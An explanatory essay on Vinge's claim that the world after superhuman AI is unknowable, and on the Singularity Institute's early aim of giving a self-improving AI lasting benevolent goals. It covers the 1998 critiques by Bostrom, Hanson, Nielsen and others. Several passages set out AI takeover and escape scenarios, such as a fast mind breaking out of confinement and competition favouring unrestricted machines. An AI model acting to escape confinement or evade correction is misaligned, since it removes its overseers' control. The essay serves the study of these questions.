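# Vinge's Unknowable Singularity and the Attempt to Design Goals That Would Last Through It

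## Superhuman intelligence, self-improving machines and the Singularity Institute

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation, through technology, of minds more intelligent than any human. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the word "singularity" this meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people would then have to discard their existing models of the future because they could not foresee what came next. In 2000 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, took up a project that appears to need the foresight Vinge thought impossible. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to give the first superhuman machine benevolent goals, designed so that the machine would keep them as it repeatedly rewrote itself.

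Both positions start from an argument about self-improving machines that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965.

### Good's argument and its proviso

Good worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, alongside Alan Turing, and later taught at Virginia Tech. According to the film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, his paper grew out of an interest in artificial neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simulated nerve cells. IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early one, the Perceptron, and he thought such networks as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he considered what would happen if somebody built one. The core of the argument takes five steps:

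1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
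5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 4 depends on the machine being able to improve on itself, and not merely on human designs. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave a reason why it could in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, then human designers can produce a machine that intelligent. The first machine is a better designer than people are, and a better designer can produce a more intelligent machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The second machine is a better designer than the first, so it can do the same, and so can each one after it.

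Chalmers noted that this argument assumes intelligence can be compared across very different systems and that each machine uses the capacity it has. A war could interrupt the sequence, people could forbid the work, or the machines might not be inclined to continue it. Even if each machine is better than the last, there may be no explosion, because the gains could shrink. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the first, the third 1 per cent more intelligent than the second, the fourth 0.1 per cent more intelligent than the third, and so on. No machine would ever be more than about 11 per cent more intelligent than the first. Good's premises don't establish how large each step would be, though he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

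Barrat pointed out that people often leave out the proviso in step 5 when they quote the passage, and Chalmers's quotation stops just short of it. The proviso changes the conclusion. On Barrat's reading, Good did not expect engineers to know how to control an ultraintelligent machine; the machine would have to tell them. But it would do so only if it were already docile. Nothing in the first four steps makes it docile, so its docility has to come from somewhere else, presumably from whoever builds the first one.

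Good had seen this some years earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that the explosion could lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He also predicted in the 1965 paper that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). His work therefore contains two ideas that later came into conflict, that people should choose the machine's aims and that they cannot imagine the world it will make.

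Vinge quoted the argument, including its proviso, but thought that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, which his former assistant gave to Barrat, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This leaves open whether anyone could build a docile machine if they had the time.

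### Seed AI, takeoff and the meanings of "singularity"

Good pictured a machine that starts far above human ability and designs its successors. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky instead proposed a "seed AI" that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to redesign itself again, until it passes the human level.

This process is recursive self-improvement. A seed AI would have to improve the part of itself that does the improving, so that each gain made it better at finding the next. Ordinary self-improvement lacks this feedback. For example, an optimising compiler, which translates source code into efficient code that a computer can run, may become faster by processing its own source code. But it gains no new methods of optimising, so repeating the exercise soon achieves nothing. The best existing example of recursive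 self-improvement that Yudkowsky could name was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to circuit design.

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds humans across intellectual tasks generally. Chalmers suggested that it should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. If superintelligence develops from a seed AI, human programmers write the first version of the program while it is still simpler than they are, and the superintelligence is a later version. The goals they write at the start are therefore at least candidates for the superintelligence's goals.

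The speed of the process determines how much time the programmers would have to notice a mistake. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence too fast for people to correct its course. A soft takeoff also ends in superintelligence, and LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the community site that Yudkowsky later founded, distinguishes the two only by speed.

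Yudkowsky's early essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996) contains a simple argument for a very fast one, which Chalmers reproduced. Assume that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AIs of human ability take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next six months, and the total comes to

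2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time speed has gone to infinity. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers noted, though it may still allow an enormous increase. He also kept this "speed explosion" apart from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky afterwards marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. He went on expecting that AIs might shoot past the human level, for other reasons as well, among them that an AI could add hardware to itself and could use its intelligence to become more intelligent.

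"Singularity" has come to mean several things. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in conversation before Vinge did, apparently to refer to ordinary technical progress. Chalmers reserved it for the intelligence explosion. He also cited a 2007 classification by Yudkowsky, who distinguished an "accelerating change" school, an "intelligence explosion" school that goes back to Good, and an "event horizon" school that goes back to Vinge. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light from inside it reaches an outside observer. Someone could accept Good's thesis about what machines would do but reject the event horizon thesis about what people can know of it.

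### From a mailing list to an institute

Much of the early discussion of these ideas took place outside universities, including on the Extropians mailing list. The list started in 1991 and drew people interested in transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Subscribers argued about AI, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. The economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took part.

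From the mid-1990s, the teenage Yudkowsky did the same. He was born in 1979 and had no formal education after high school. By his own account, he knew how he would spend his life as soon as he read a passage by Vinge about intelligences greater than our own, in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. The passage describes a point at which extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky later tried to plan for what lay past that point.

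Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives its first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The capitalized "Friendly" was the Institute's own term. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article published on the site KurzweilAI, defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In its design work, the Institute also required the AI to stay that way as it improved itself.

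The founders intended to build this machine. In an April 2001 announcement, preserved as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said the Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to exceed human ability. He called people who worked to bring the Singularity about "Singularitarians". *The Plan to Singularity* set a target date of 2010, preferably 2005, because he feared that weapons based on nanotechnology might wipe out humanity first. He conceded that these were deadlines, not the most likely dates.

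The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. It had handed its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and the two agreed that their similar names would confuse people. MIRI (2013) said its mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. But the official wording had changed since 2000, when the mission was to create the AI. By 2013, according to Timelines, the mission was to ensure a positive impact, and to build such an AI "as necessary".

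### What it could mean to design goals for the unknowable

Designing something means choosing its features for their effects. An engineer specifies a thicker beam because she expects the bridge to carry more weight, and she would have no reason to prefer it if she had no idea what difference it would make. Vinge's thesis seems to leave the designer of a superhuman mind with no such reason for choosing its goals. If people can know nothing at all about what follows the Singularity, they cannot know that an AI that starts with benevolent goals will turn out any better than one that starts with hostile or randomly chosen goals.

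Taken that strictly, the thesis undermines fear as much as hope, because the claim that superintelligence will probably destroy humanity is also a forecast about what follows the Singularity. Anyone who thinks the danger is real, as Vinge did, must therefore accept that people can know something about what comes after. The dispute is then about what they can know and whether it is enough to act on.

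In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) required a design that would hold for AIs "perhaps far beyond" the point at which they can make plans in the real world. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long term. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Once such an AI has outgrown its programmers, they can dependably influence it only through the goals it has kept.

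The project makes sense only if two predictions hold. The first is that an AI that starts with a certain goal will keep it through thousands of revisions to its own code. The second is that if a superintelligence has that goal, the world will tend to move towards it. Neither prediction requires anyone to foresee what the machine will invent or which steps it will take. But both are claims about what happens after the Singularity, and an unrestricted event horizon thesis rules out all such claims.

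The main dates in the dispute run from Vinge's first use of the term to the Institute's first full design:

- 1983: Vinge introduces the term "singularity" in an opinion article.
- 1993: Vinge presents his essay on the Singularity at a symposium that NASA co-sponsors.
- 1996: Yudkowsky, aged seventeen, writes "Staring into the Singularity".
- 1998: Hanson collects comments on Vinge's essay, Yudkowsky's among them, and Yudkowsky publishes the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI".
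- 2001: The Singularity Institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* on 15 June.

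## What Vinge said could not be known

### From a rejected story to a NASA symposium

Vinge first met the problem as a writer of fiction. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human to receive the same treatment. When Vinge tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, opening his letter by saying that no one, including Vinge, could write that story. A human author can work out what a chimpanzee with a human mind would do, but to write a character far more intelligent than himself, he would need thoughts that are beyond him.

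Vinge told this anecdote in a note to the story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). *Vinge's Law*, an online article on the difficulty of writing such characters, reproduces the note. It includes the passage about the breakdown of extrapolation that had such an effect on the young Yudkowsky. Vinge wrote that at this point "new models must be applied", and added that a bright man like Mark Twain could predict television but a dog never could.

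By then Vinge had been using the word "singularity" for several years. He told Jayme Lynn Blaschke in a 2003 interview that he first used it in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In January 1983 he wrote an opinion column about it for the magazine *Omni*, which he called his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the column's central passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and said that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. He thought an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

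This comparison is with the centre of a black hole, whereas the later name "event horizon thesis" refers to its boundary, which limits what outsiders can see. At the centre, the equations of general relativity stop giving meaningful answers, and physicists need a different theory. The story note is close to this idea, because Vinge expected new models to take over where the old ones broke down. Anyone who had such a model could make forecasts again. But the same sentence in the note ends with the world passing beyond our understanding, which seems to leave no human able to use the new models.

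Vinge made his fullest statement ten years after the column, at a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", this time without mentioning new models. He again discussed science fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to an age after humans.

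### The argument from animals to people

Vinge did not set out his reasoning as a list of premises. Put together from these texts, it goes roughly as follows:

1. People forecast by running a model of the world in their heads and asking "what if?". When the outcome depends on what somebody will want or invent, the model has to include minds, and forecasters base these on human minds, including their own.
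2. After the Singularity, minds more intelligent than any human will drive events.
3. A mind cannot model a mind of a better kind, just as animals cannot model people.
4. Human models will therefore fail for what happens after the Singularity.

In the 1993 paper, Vinge used the "what if?" account of human thinking to explain why people solve problems faster than natural selection does. He only implied that forecasters rely on human minds, but that point explains why he thought this transition different from earlier ones. The printing press had effects that nobody foresaw, but the people who produced those effects had the same sort of mind as those who failed to foresee them.

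Premise 2 separates Vinge's view from a general worry about the pace of change. In a 2001 *Locus* interview, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He had written in 1993 that without superhuman minds there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. But premise 2 is itself a forecast about the time after the Singularity. If the conclusion applied to every such forecast, it would undermine one of the argument's own premises.

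The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Vinge supported only with a comparison. He wrote in 1993 that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two after the event, above all the rise of humankind among the animals. Animals come up repeatedly in the paper, but mostly in support of other conclusions. He compared human invention with natural selection to argue that change would be fast. He used rabbits, robins and chimpanzees to discuss who would be whose tool, and the way people treat animals to suggest how badly the machines might treat people. Only the comparisons about what a dog can think concern what can be known.

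These comparisons show that effort cannot close every gap in ability. A dog that tried harder would not get any closer to the idea of television. They don't show that the gap between people and superhuman minds would be of this sort. To show that, Vinge would have had to say what the dog lacks and then show that people lack something comparable, and in 1993 he did neither. His critics raised the matter in 1998, but he continued to make such comparisons. In a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon, and that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people.

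### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that is superhuman only in its speed. He imagined one that thinks a million times faster than the people around it, so that an hour for them would be about 114 years for it. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own.

"Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what this would be like, and illustrated it with a dog's mind run at very high speed. He asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight, and evidently thought not. He added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, so the difference lies in how the mind is organised.

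The claim that the future is unknowable assumes a strongly superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind would think human thoughts, only faster. People could not keep up with it, but they could reason about what it would want and try to do, as they do about each other, and with enough time they could follow any of its plans. According to *Vinge's Law*, the science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that the author spent months composing. An author can therefore imitate a fast mind by working slowly, but the extra time will not supply ideas that the author is incapable of having.

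A good part of the 1993 case for upheaval is about speed. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People run simulations in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than that, and machines would run the simulations faster still. This is a reason to expect rapid change, but a machine that ran human-style simulations faster would be only weakly superhuman. Vinge's argument for an unknowable world also needed minds of a better kind. He assumed that rapid progress would soon produce them, following Good's argument that machines would design better machines. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence had only the weak kind in mind, and recommended thinking about the strong kind to get "our best guesses" about the world after the Singularity.

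Vinge recommended a way of making guesses about something he called unknowable, which is odd, and he went on to make some himself. He thought strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. He was arguing that such beings would be deeply strange to us, but these are fairly specific statements about what they would be like.

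### Prediction, comprehension and control

In these texts Vinge says interchangeably that people cannot predict what happens after the Singularity, that they cannot comprehend it and that they cannot control it. He writes that science fiction writers' extrapolations end in "the unknowable", that the world passes beyond our understanding, and that the change is a runaway "beyond any hope of control". These are different claims, and a person could accept any one and reject the others.

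Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before Newton explained them. Anyone can understand how a die tumbles, but nobody can tell which face will end up on top. Astronomers understand eclipses and predict them to the second, but cannot change them. People bred wolves into sheepdogs over thousands of years while knowing nothing about genes, so control, like prediction, doesn't always require understanding.

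*On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as the inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its goals, even if people know the goals. The paper treats this as related to incomprehensibility but not the same, and allows that people might still predict better than chance. This is much narrower than the view that *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) attributes to Vinge, that there is a horizon beyond which we can predict nothing.

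Vinge's dog analogy best supports the claim about comprehension and only partly supports the claim about prediction. A dog cannot predict that people will invent television, because it would first need the idea of television. But it can predict quite well when its owner will come home and what happens when somebody picks up the lead, without knowing what a job is or why people go for walks. If people were to superhuman minds as dogs are to people, they could not foresee those minds' inventions, but they might still be able to foresee other things.

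A future that people cannot understand could still go well for them. Vinge described one, which he called "the Asimov dream". Isaac Asimov's fictional robots have built-in laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Vinge imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish ("whatever that means") and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live in a universe that they never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods". He called the dream wonderful but did not believe in it, for a reason unrelated to the limits of human understanding.

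### Why competition would favour the unrestricted machine

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position. But he thought that people could use them safely, by confining them physically or by surrounding them with rules. Vinge believed that physical confinement was impractical, because a mind that thought much faster than its keepers would sooner or later find a way out. Against rules built into the machine's own mind, like Asimov's, Vinge offered a different argument:

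1. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them.
2. People compete with one another, and greater ability brings an advantage.
3. Competition will therefore favour the more dangerous, unrestricted machines.

Vinge had already used the second step to argue against banning the research. He wrote that every advance in automation offers such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law or custom against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He said the work would go on even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it.

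This is a forecast about how people would behave before the Singularity, and it relies on ordinary reasoning about incentives. Someone who thought we could fully understand superhuman minds could still accept it. It also assumes that safe rules are possible, because if nobody could write rules that held, there would be no safe machine for competition to drive out. Vinge's argument here is that people would not choose the safe machine even if they could build it.

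The weakest part of Vinge's argument is the claim that making a machine safe makes it less capable, for which he gave no example or further reason. The claim is plausible for prohibitions, since a trading program that has to wait for approval of each trade will lose money to one that doesn't. It is less plausible for a machine whose goals give it no reason to do what the rules would forbid. Honesty doesn't make a bookkeeper worse at arithmetic, though an honest bookkeeper will refuse to do some things for a client that a dishonest one would do. Vinge considered rules that restrict what a mind can do, but he did not ask whether a mind with benevolent aims of its own would be at the same disadvantage.

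The step about competition is stronger, but it depends on how the Singularity arrives. If many superhuman machines appear over decades, buyers and governments can compare them, and the abler ones will tend to win. If the first one brings on the runaway within hours, there is no time to compare machines. Developers would then be competing to finish first, and one who spent an extra year on safety might lose to one who did not. Vinge's conclusion could survive in this form, but safety would be a disadvantage because it takes time, whereas he argued that it makes machines less able. Neither form of the argument proves that control is impossible. A developer with a long enough lead, or with a way of making a safe machine as quickly as an unsafe one, would not have to choose between safety and finishing first.

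### Starting conditions and the best case

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity or confine its products, but he also noted that people are the ones who start it, and that "even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things". He wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions, and so to make things happen in ways that are "less inimical than others". But he cautioned that, as with an avalanche, it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

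This passage is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing about the future beyond the Singularity is knowable. Calling one way of starting less inimical than another implies that they lead to different results, some better for people than others. Vinge accepted that difference, though he doubted that anyone could tell which start was which. The paper's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", also implies that what people do might affect whether they survive.

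Vinge also compared AI with "intelligence amplification", the use of computers, networks and eventually direct links to the brain to make people more intelligent. He thought amplification was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped it would also be safer, but he came to doubt this. Amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", he thought, because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. He raised the possibility that a creature built from nothing would be much more benign than one that began with "fang and talon". This could only be true if traits present at the beginning can persist in a superhuman mind and affect how it behaves, which anyone who wants to design a machine's goals also has to assume.

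Vinge then asked what people should wish for if they could shape the Singularity as they liked. He answered that humans should become their own successors, and that knowledge of their roots should temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were should be treated kindly, perhaps by being made to look like the masters of godlike slaves. There could be a golden age in which progress continued and people lived forever, or at least as long as the universe could support them.

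Even this best case troubled Vinge. He argued that a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it had been. This makes the wish to live forever unclear, because someone could know exactly what would happen and still not know whether to count it as survival.

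Vinge also thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate, unchanging minds with narrow channels of communication between them. He still saw "glimmerings" of what ethics might apply in a rule he attributed to Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, and perhaps in distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He thought that much of what people value, including knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost.

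### How much planning the 1993 paper rules out

Vinge sometimes claimed that nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for the magazine *Wired*, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In the 2003 interview with Blaschke, he called the world afterwards "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". At other times he was more moderate. In 1998 he was willing to settle for "less knowable", and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The milder wording fits the 1993 paper better. If nothing could be known, he could not have described the niches in which machines with human-level ability would go on working for more capable ones, or said that some ways of starting are less harmful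 than others.

If the paper's arguments hold, people cannot plan around particular inventions or decisions of superhuman minds, and they cannot rely on a ban, because somebody will break it, or on supervising the machines afterwards and correcting them when they go wrong. That leaves whatever people can settle in advance. The paper gives no reason to think such planning is impossible in principle, but it offers very little help. Vinge had no method for finding the right nudge and expected competition to push people towards the wrong one.

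When he annotated the paper in 2003, Vinge added a comment to the avalanche passage saying that the speed of the transition might determine whether foresight and good planning could make any difference. He thought a hard takeoff of a few hundred hours would be very hard to plan for, while a soft takeoff lasting decades, or perhaps more than a century, seemed "much more amenable to planning and to thoughtful experimentation". Speed is therefore a separate obstacle. Superhuman minds would be just as far beyond us after a soft takeoff, but people could watch the intermediate stages and learn from them.

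Vinge took the same position in two talks in 2005. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) advised his audience to distrust any single grand projection, work out several credible scenarios and watch for signs of each. He compared his speculation about software after the Singularity to a tadpole speculating about wetland management, but he thought a transition lasting years might leave "time to plan" and to build goodwill with the new minds. In the September talk, he was more pessimistic about a transition of under 100 hours, which he said would give no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake and would quite possibly be beyond any rational planning.

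In 1993 the avalanche stood mainly for the large effects of small causes. By 2005 it stood for an event too sudden for anyone to respond to. The two uses are compatible. If the transition takes only hours, people will be unable to respond during it, and only the plans they have already carried out can matter, including whatever they have built into the first machine.

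## The 1998 dispute over whether the future after superintelligence can be planned for

Vinge sometimes wrote that people can know nothing about the world after the Singularity, and sometimes only that they can know less than before. In 1998 a group of his readers questioned him about the difference. Robin Hanson organised the exchange because he thought conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically. He asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version and limited each of them to 1,500 words (Hanson, 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*).

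Thirteen people sent comments. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists everyone he invited, including I. J. Good and Eric Drexler, neither of whom wrote one. Vinge replied to each comment, and for two weeks from 6 September anyone could join the argument on the Extropians mailing list. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments.

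Vinge noted in his replies that the 1998 critics objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Most critics he had met before then had doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind.

### Bostrom's argument from values

Nick Bostrom thought that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- **Verticality:** a point at which technology develops extremely fast.
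- **Superintelligence:** the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom pointed out that Unpredictability doesn't follow from the other two. People might have foreseen much of the result even if superhuman machines transformed the world very quickly. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had already objected to building unpredictability into the definition of the Singularity, because the Singularity would then be relative to the observer. It would not occur for anyone who could make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, however violently everything else changed.

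Bostrom called Unpredictability a very strong claim because it means that knowledge of the world after the Singularity is impossible to get, not just limited so far. He argued that if it were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity happen in a desirable way, because nobody could anticipate how present actions would affect that world.

Unpredictability isn't false just because this conclusion is unwelcome, so Bostrom needed separate grounds for rejecting it. He began with two forecasts. The first was that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, presumably because most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy. The second was that if several superhuman agents competed, some of their behavior would be predictable from economics.

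Bostrom's main argument was that somebody who knew a superintelligence's values could predict, in outline, what the world would become, because its technology would let it make the world conform to those values. He expected people to be able to influence the values, since they would create the first superintelligence or perhaps turn into it. He denied that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and take up some worthier purpose, which he thought was at most a tendency of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he could not imagine why anybody would build it.

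From this he developed what he called the track hypothesis. It starts from the values that the most influential people are fairly likely to hold when the first superintelligence is created. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. The future then consists of a small number of tracks, and once events are on one, they continue to its attractor. If the dominant value were pleasure, for instance, matter throughout the colonised region would gradually, or perhaps very quickly, take the form that produces the most pleasure.

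Bostrom acknowledged that it might be hard to work out which physical structure would produce the most pleasure, and that people might have no idea what such extreme bliss would feel like. He agreed that posthumans could in that sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought people might still predict many aspects of posthuman behaviour.

The hypothesis is weaker as a forecast than it looks. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake might give a superintelligence unintended values, but he assumed that otherwise it would have its creators' values. If such mistakes are common, we can predict little about which track the world will take from what influential people want. There would be many more tracks, most of them leading to things nobody wanted. Also, not every value is about getting as much of something as possible. A person who wants others to keep their promises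 does not usually want the universe filled with as many kept promises as possible. And several superintelligences with different values might compromise or fight, so that the world settled into none of the attractors. Bostrom suspected that there might be only one superintelligence, but he gave no reason in the comment.

However, planning requires less than the track hypothesis. It requires only that a superintelligence would tend to produce a better world with some values than with others, and that people can influence which values it has. Someone who accepts both claims can have a reason to work on a machine's values without being able to list the tracks or say where any of them ends.

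### What a goldfish lacks

In his own comment, Hanson took Vinge to be assuming a single scale of intelligence, on which no creature can understand anything about a creature far above it. But theories of language, logic and computation distinguish most sharply between systems general enough to express a very wide range of claims and systems that can do only a few particular things. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans can think abstractly, so the goldfish's failure gives no reason to expect that we would similarly fail to understand a superintelligence.

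In 1993 Vinge had set people apart from animals by their ability to ask "what if?" in their heads, but he used this to explain why people solve problems faster, not why animals cannot understand them. If what a goldfish lacks is abstract thought, Vinge would have to name some further ability that superhuman minds will have and people cannot even grasp. Hanson accepted that the best account of the new minds might use concepts that nobody has yet developed. But he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them, or could not follow an explanation, and he noted how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Nor does one person have to hold the whole explanation, because groups already understand and manage systems that are too complex for any of their members. (Damien Sullivan, who was arguing against Yudkowsky, similarly held that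 people could comprehend anything a superhuman mind could, given time and data.)

Hanson's argument is a good answer to the claim that superhuman minds are beyond comprehension, but it gives less reason to think people can plan for the future after superintelligence. Isaac Newton could presumably have understood the transistor if somebody had spent a few months explaining it to him, but he could not have forecast the computer industry. A planner has to know the relevant facts beforehand, while Hanson showed at most that people could understand them once somebody had discovered and explained them. After the Singularity, superhuman minds might be the only ones able to explain them, and they might choose not to.

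Hal Finney, another of Hanson's invitees, gave a different answer in the open discussion. He was willing to suppose that people will be to superhuman minds as insects are to people. Insects do not understand us, but Finney argued that evolution has given them a working model of their surroundings that lets them cope fairly well with humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets. Lice and cockroaches have thrived in human company, often at our expense. Insects can predict what matters to them without knowing anything about human society, and he thought people might similarly draw some simple conclusions about how superhuman minds would behave.

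Finney's example separates prediction from understanding more clearly than Hanson's does, but it is not very reassuring. Butterflies evolved their caution over many generations in which the less cautious ones died. People would have no such history when they first met superhuman minds. And even a butterfly that reliably flies away from people has no defence against a farmer who sprays the field.

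### Unequal odds and fixed limits

Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He thought that calling something predictable means only that we do not assign equal probabilities to all possible futures. Before the American presidential election between Bill Clinton and Bob Dole, for example, nobody could be sure who would win, but the available information made a Clinton victory very probable. On this definition, the strong version of Vinge's claim means that people have no grounds for thinking any future after the Singularity more likely than any other, which Nielsen found ridiculous.

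He argued that people can at least exclude some futures. Even a superintelligence would face the limits of physics and mathematics. If special relativity is right, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think that neither is possible. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. They derived this from facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can go on discovering limits even without new physics. In mathematics, for example, no ordinary computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out an enormous circuit's output from a compact description of the circuit.

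Vinge recalled saying, or having one of his characters say, that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and objectively measure success. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that were unattainable.

Nielsen admitted that such constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about later social, political or economic institutions. The limits disprove the claim that people can know nothing about the later world, but they hold whatever people do now, so they give planners no reason to choose one action over another. A benevolent superintelligence and a hostile one, for example, would be equally unable to send signals faster than light. A limit would be more useful if it guaranteed that some safeguard would hold against any machine, but Nielsen did not offer one.

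### Vinge's milder claim

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would then lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that human-level cognition is enough to understand higher levels in a general way.

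Vinge instead offered considerations that supported his intuition. One, which Hanson quoted on the mailing list, was that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. Vinge admitted that several of the considerations depended on assumptions about superhumanity, particularly analogies with distributed systems, in which many linked computers share the work. Near the end of the open discussion, he returned to this analogy and said he could not see how the ordinary idea of a lasting self would apply to the short-lived, shifting processes in such a system if each had human ability or more. This is a reason to expect that we would struggle to describe such minds, or to say whether a particular person had survived in one, but it has little bearing on whether we could predict what they would do to the world.

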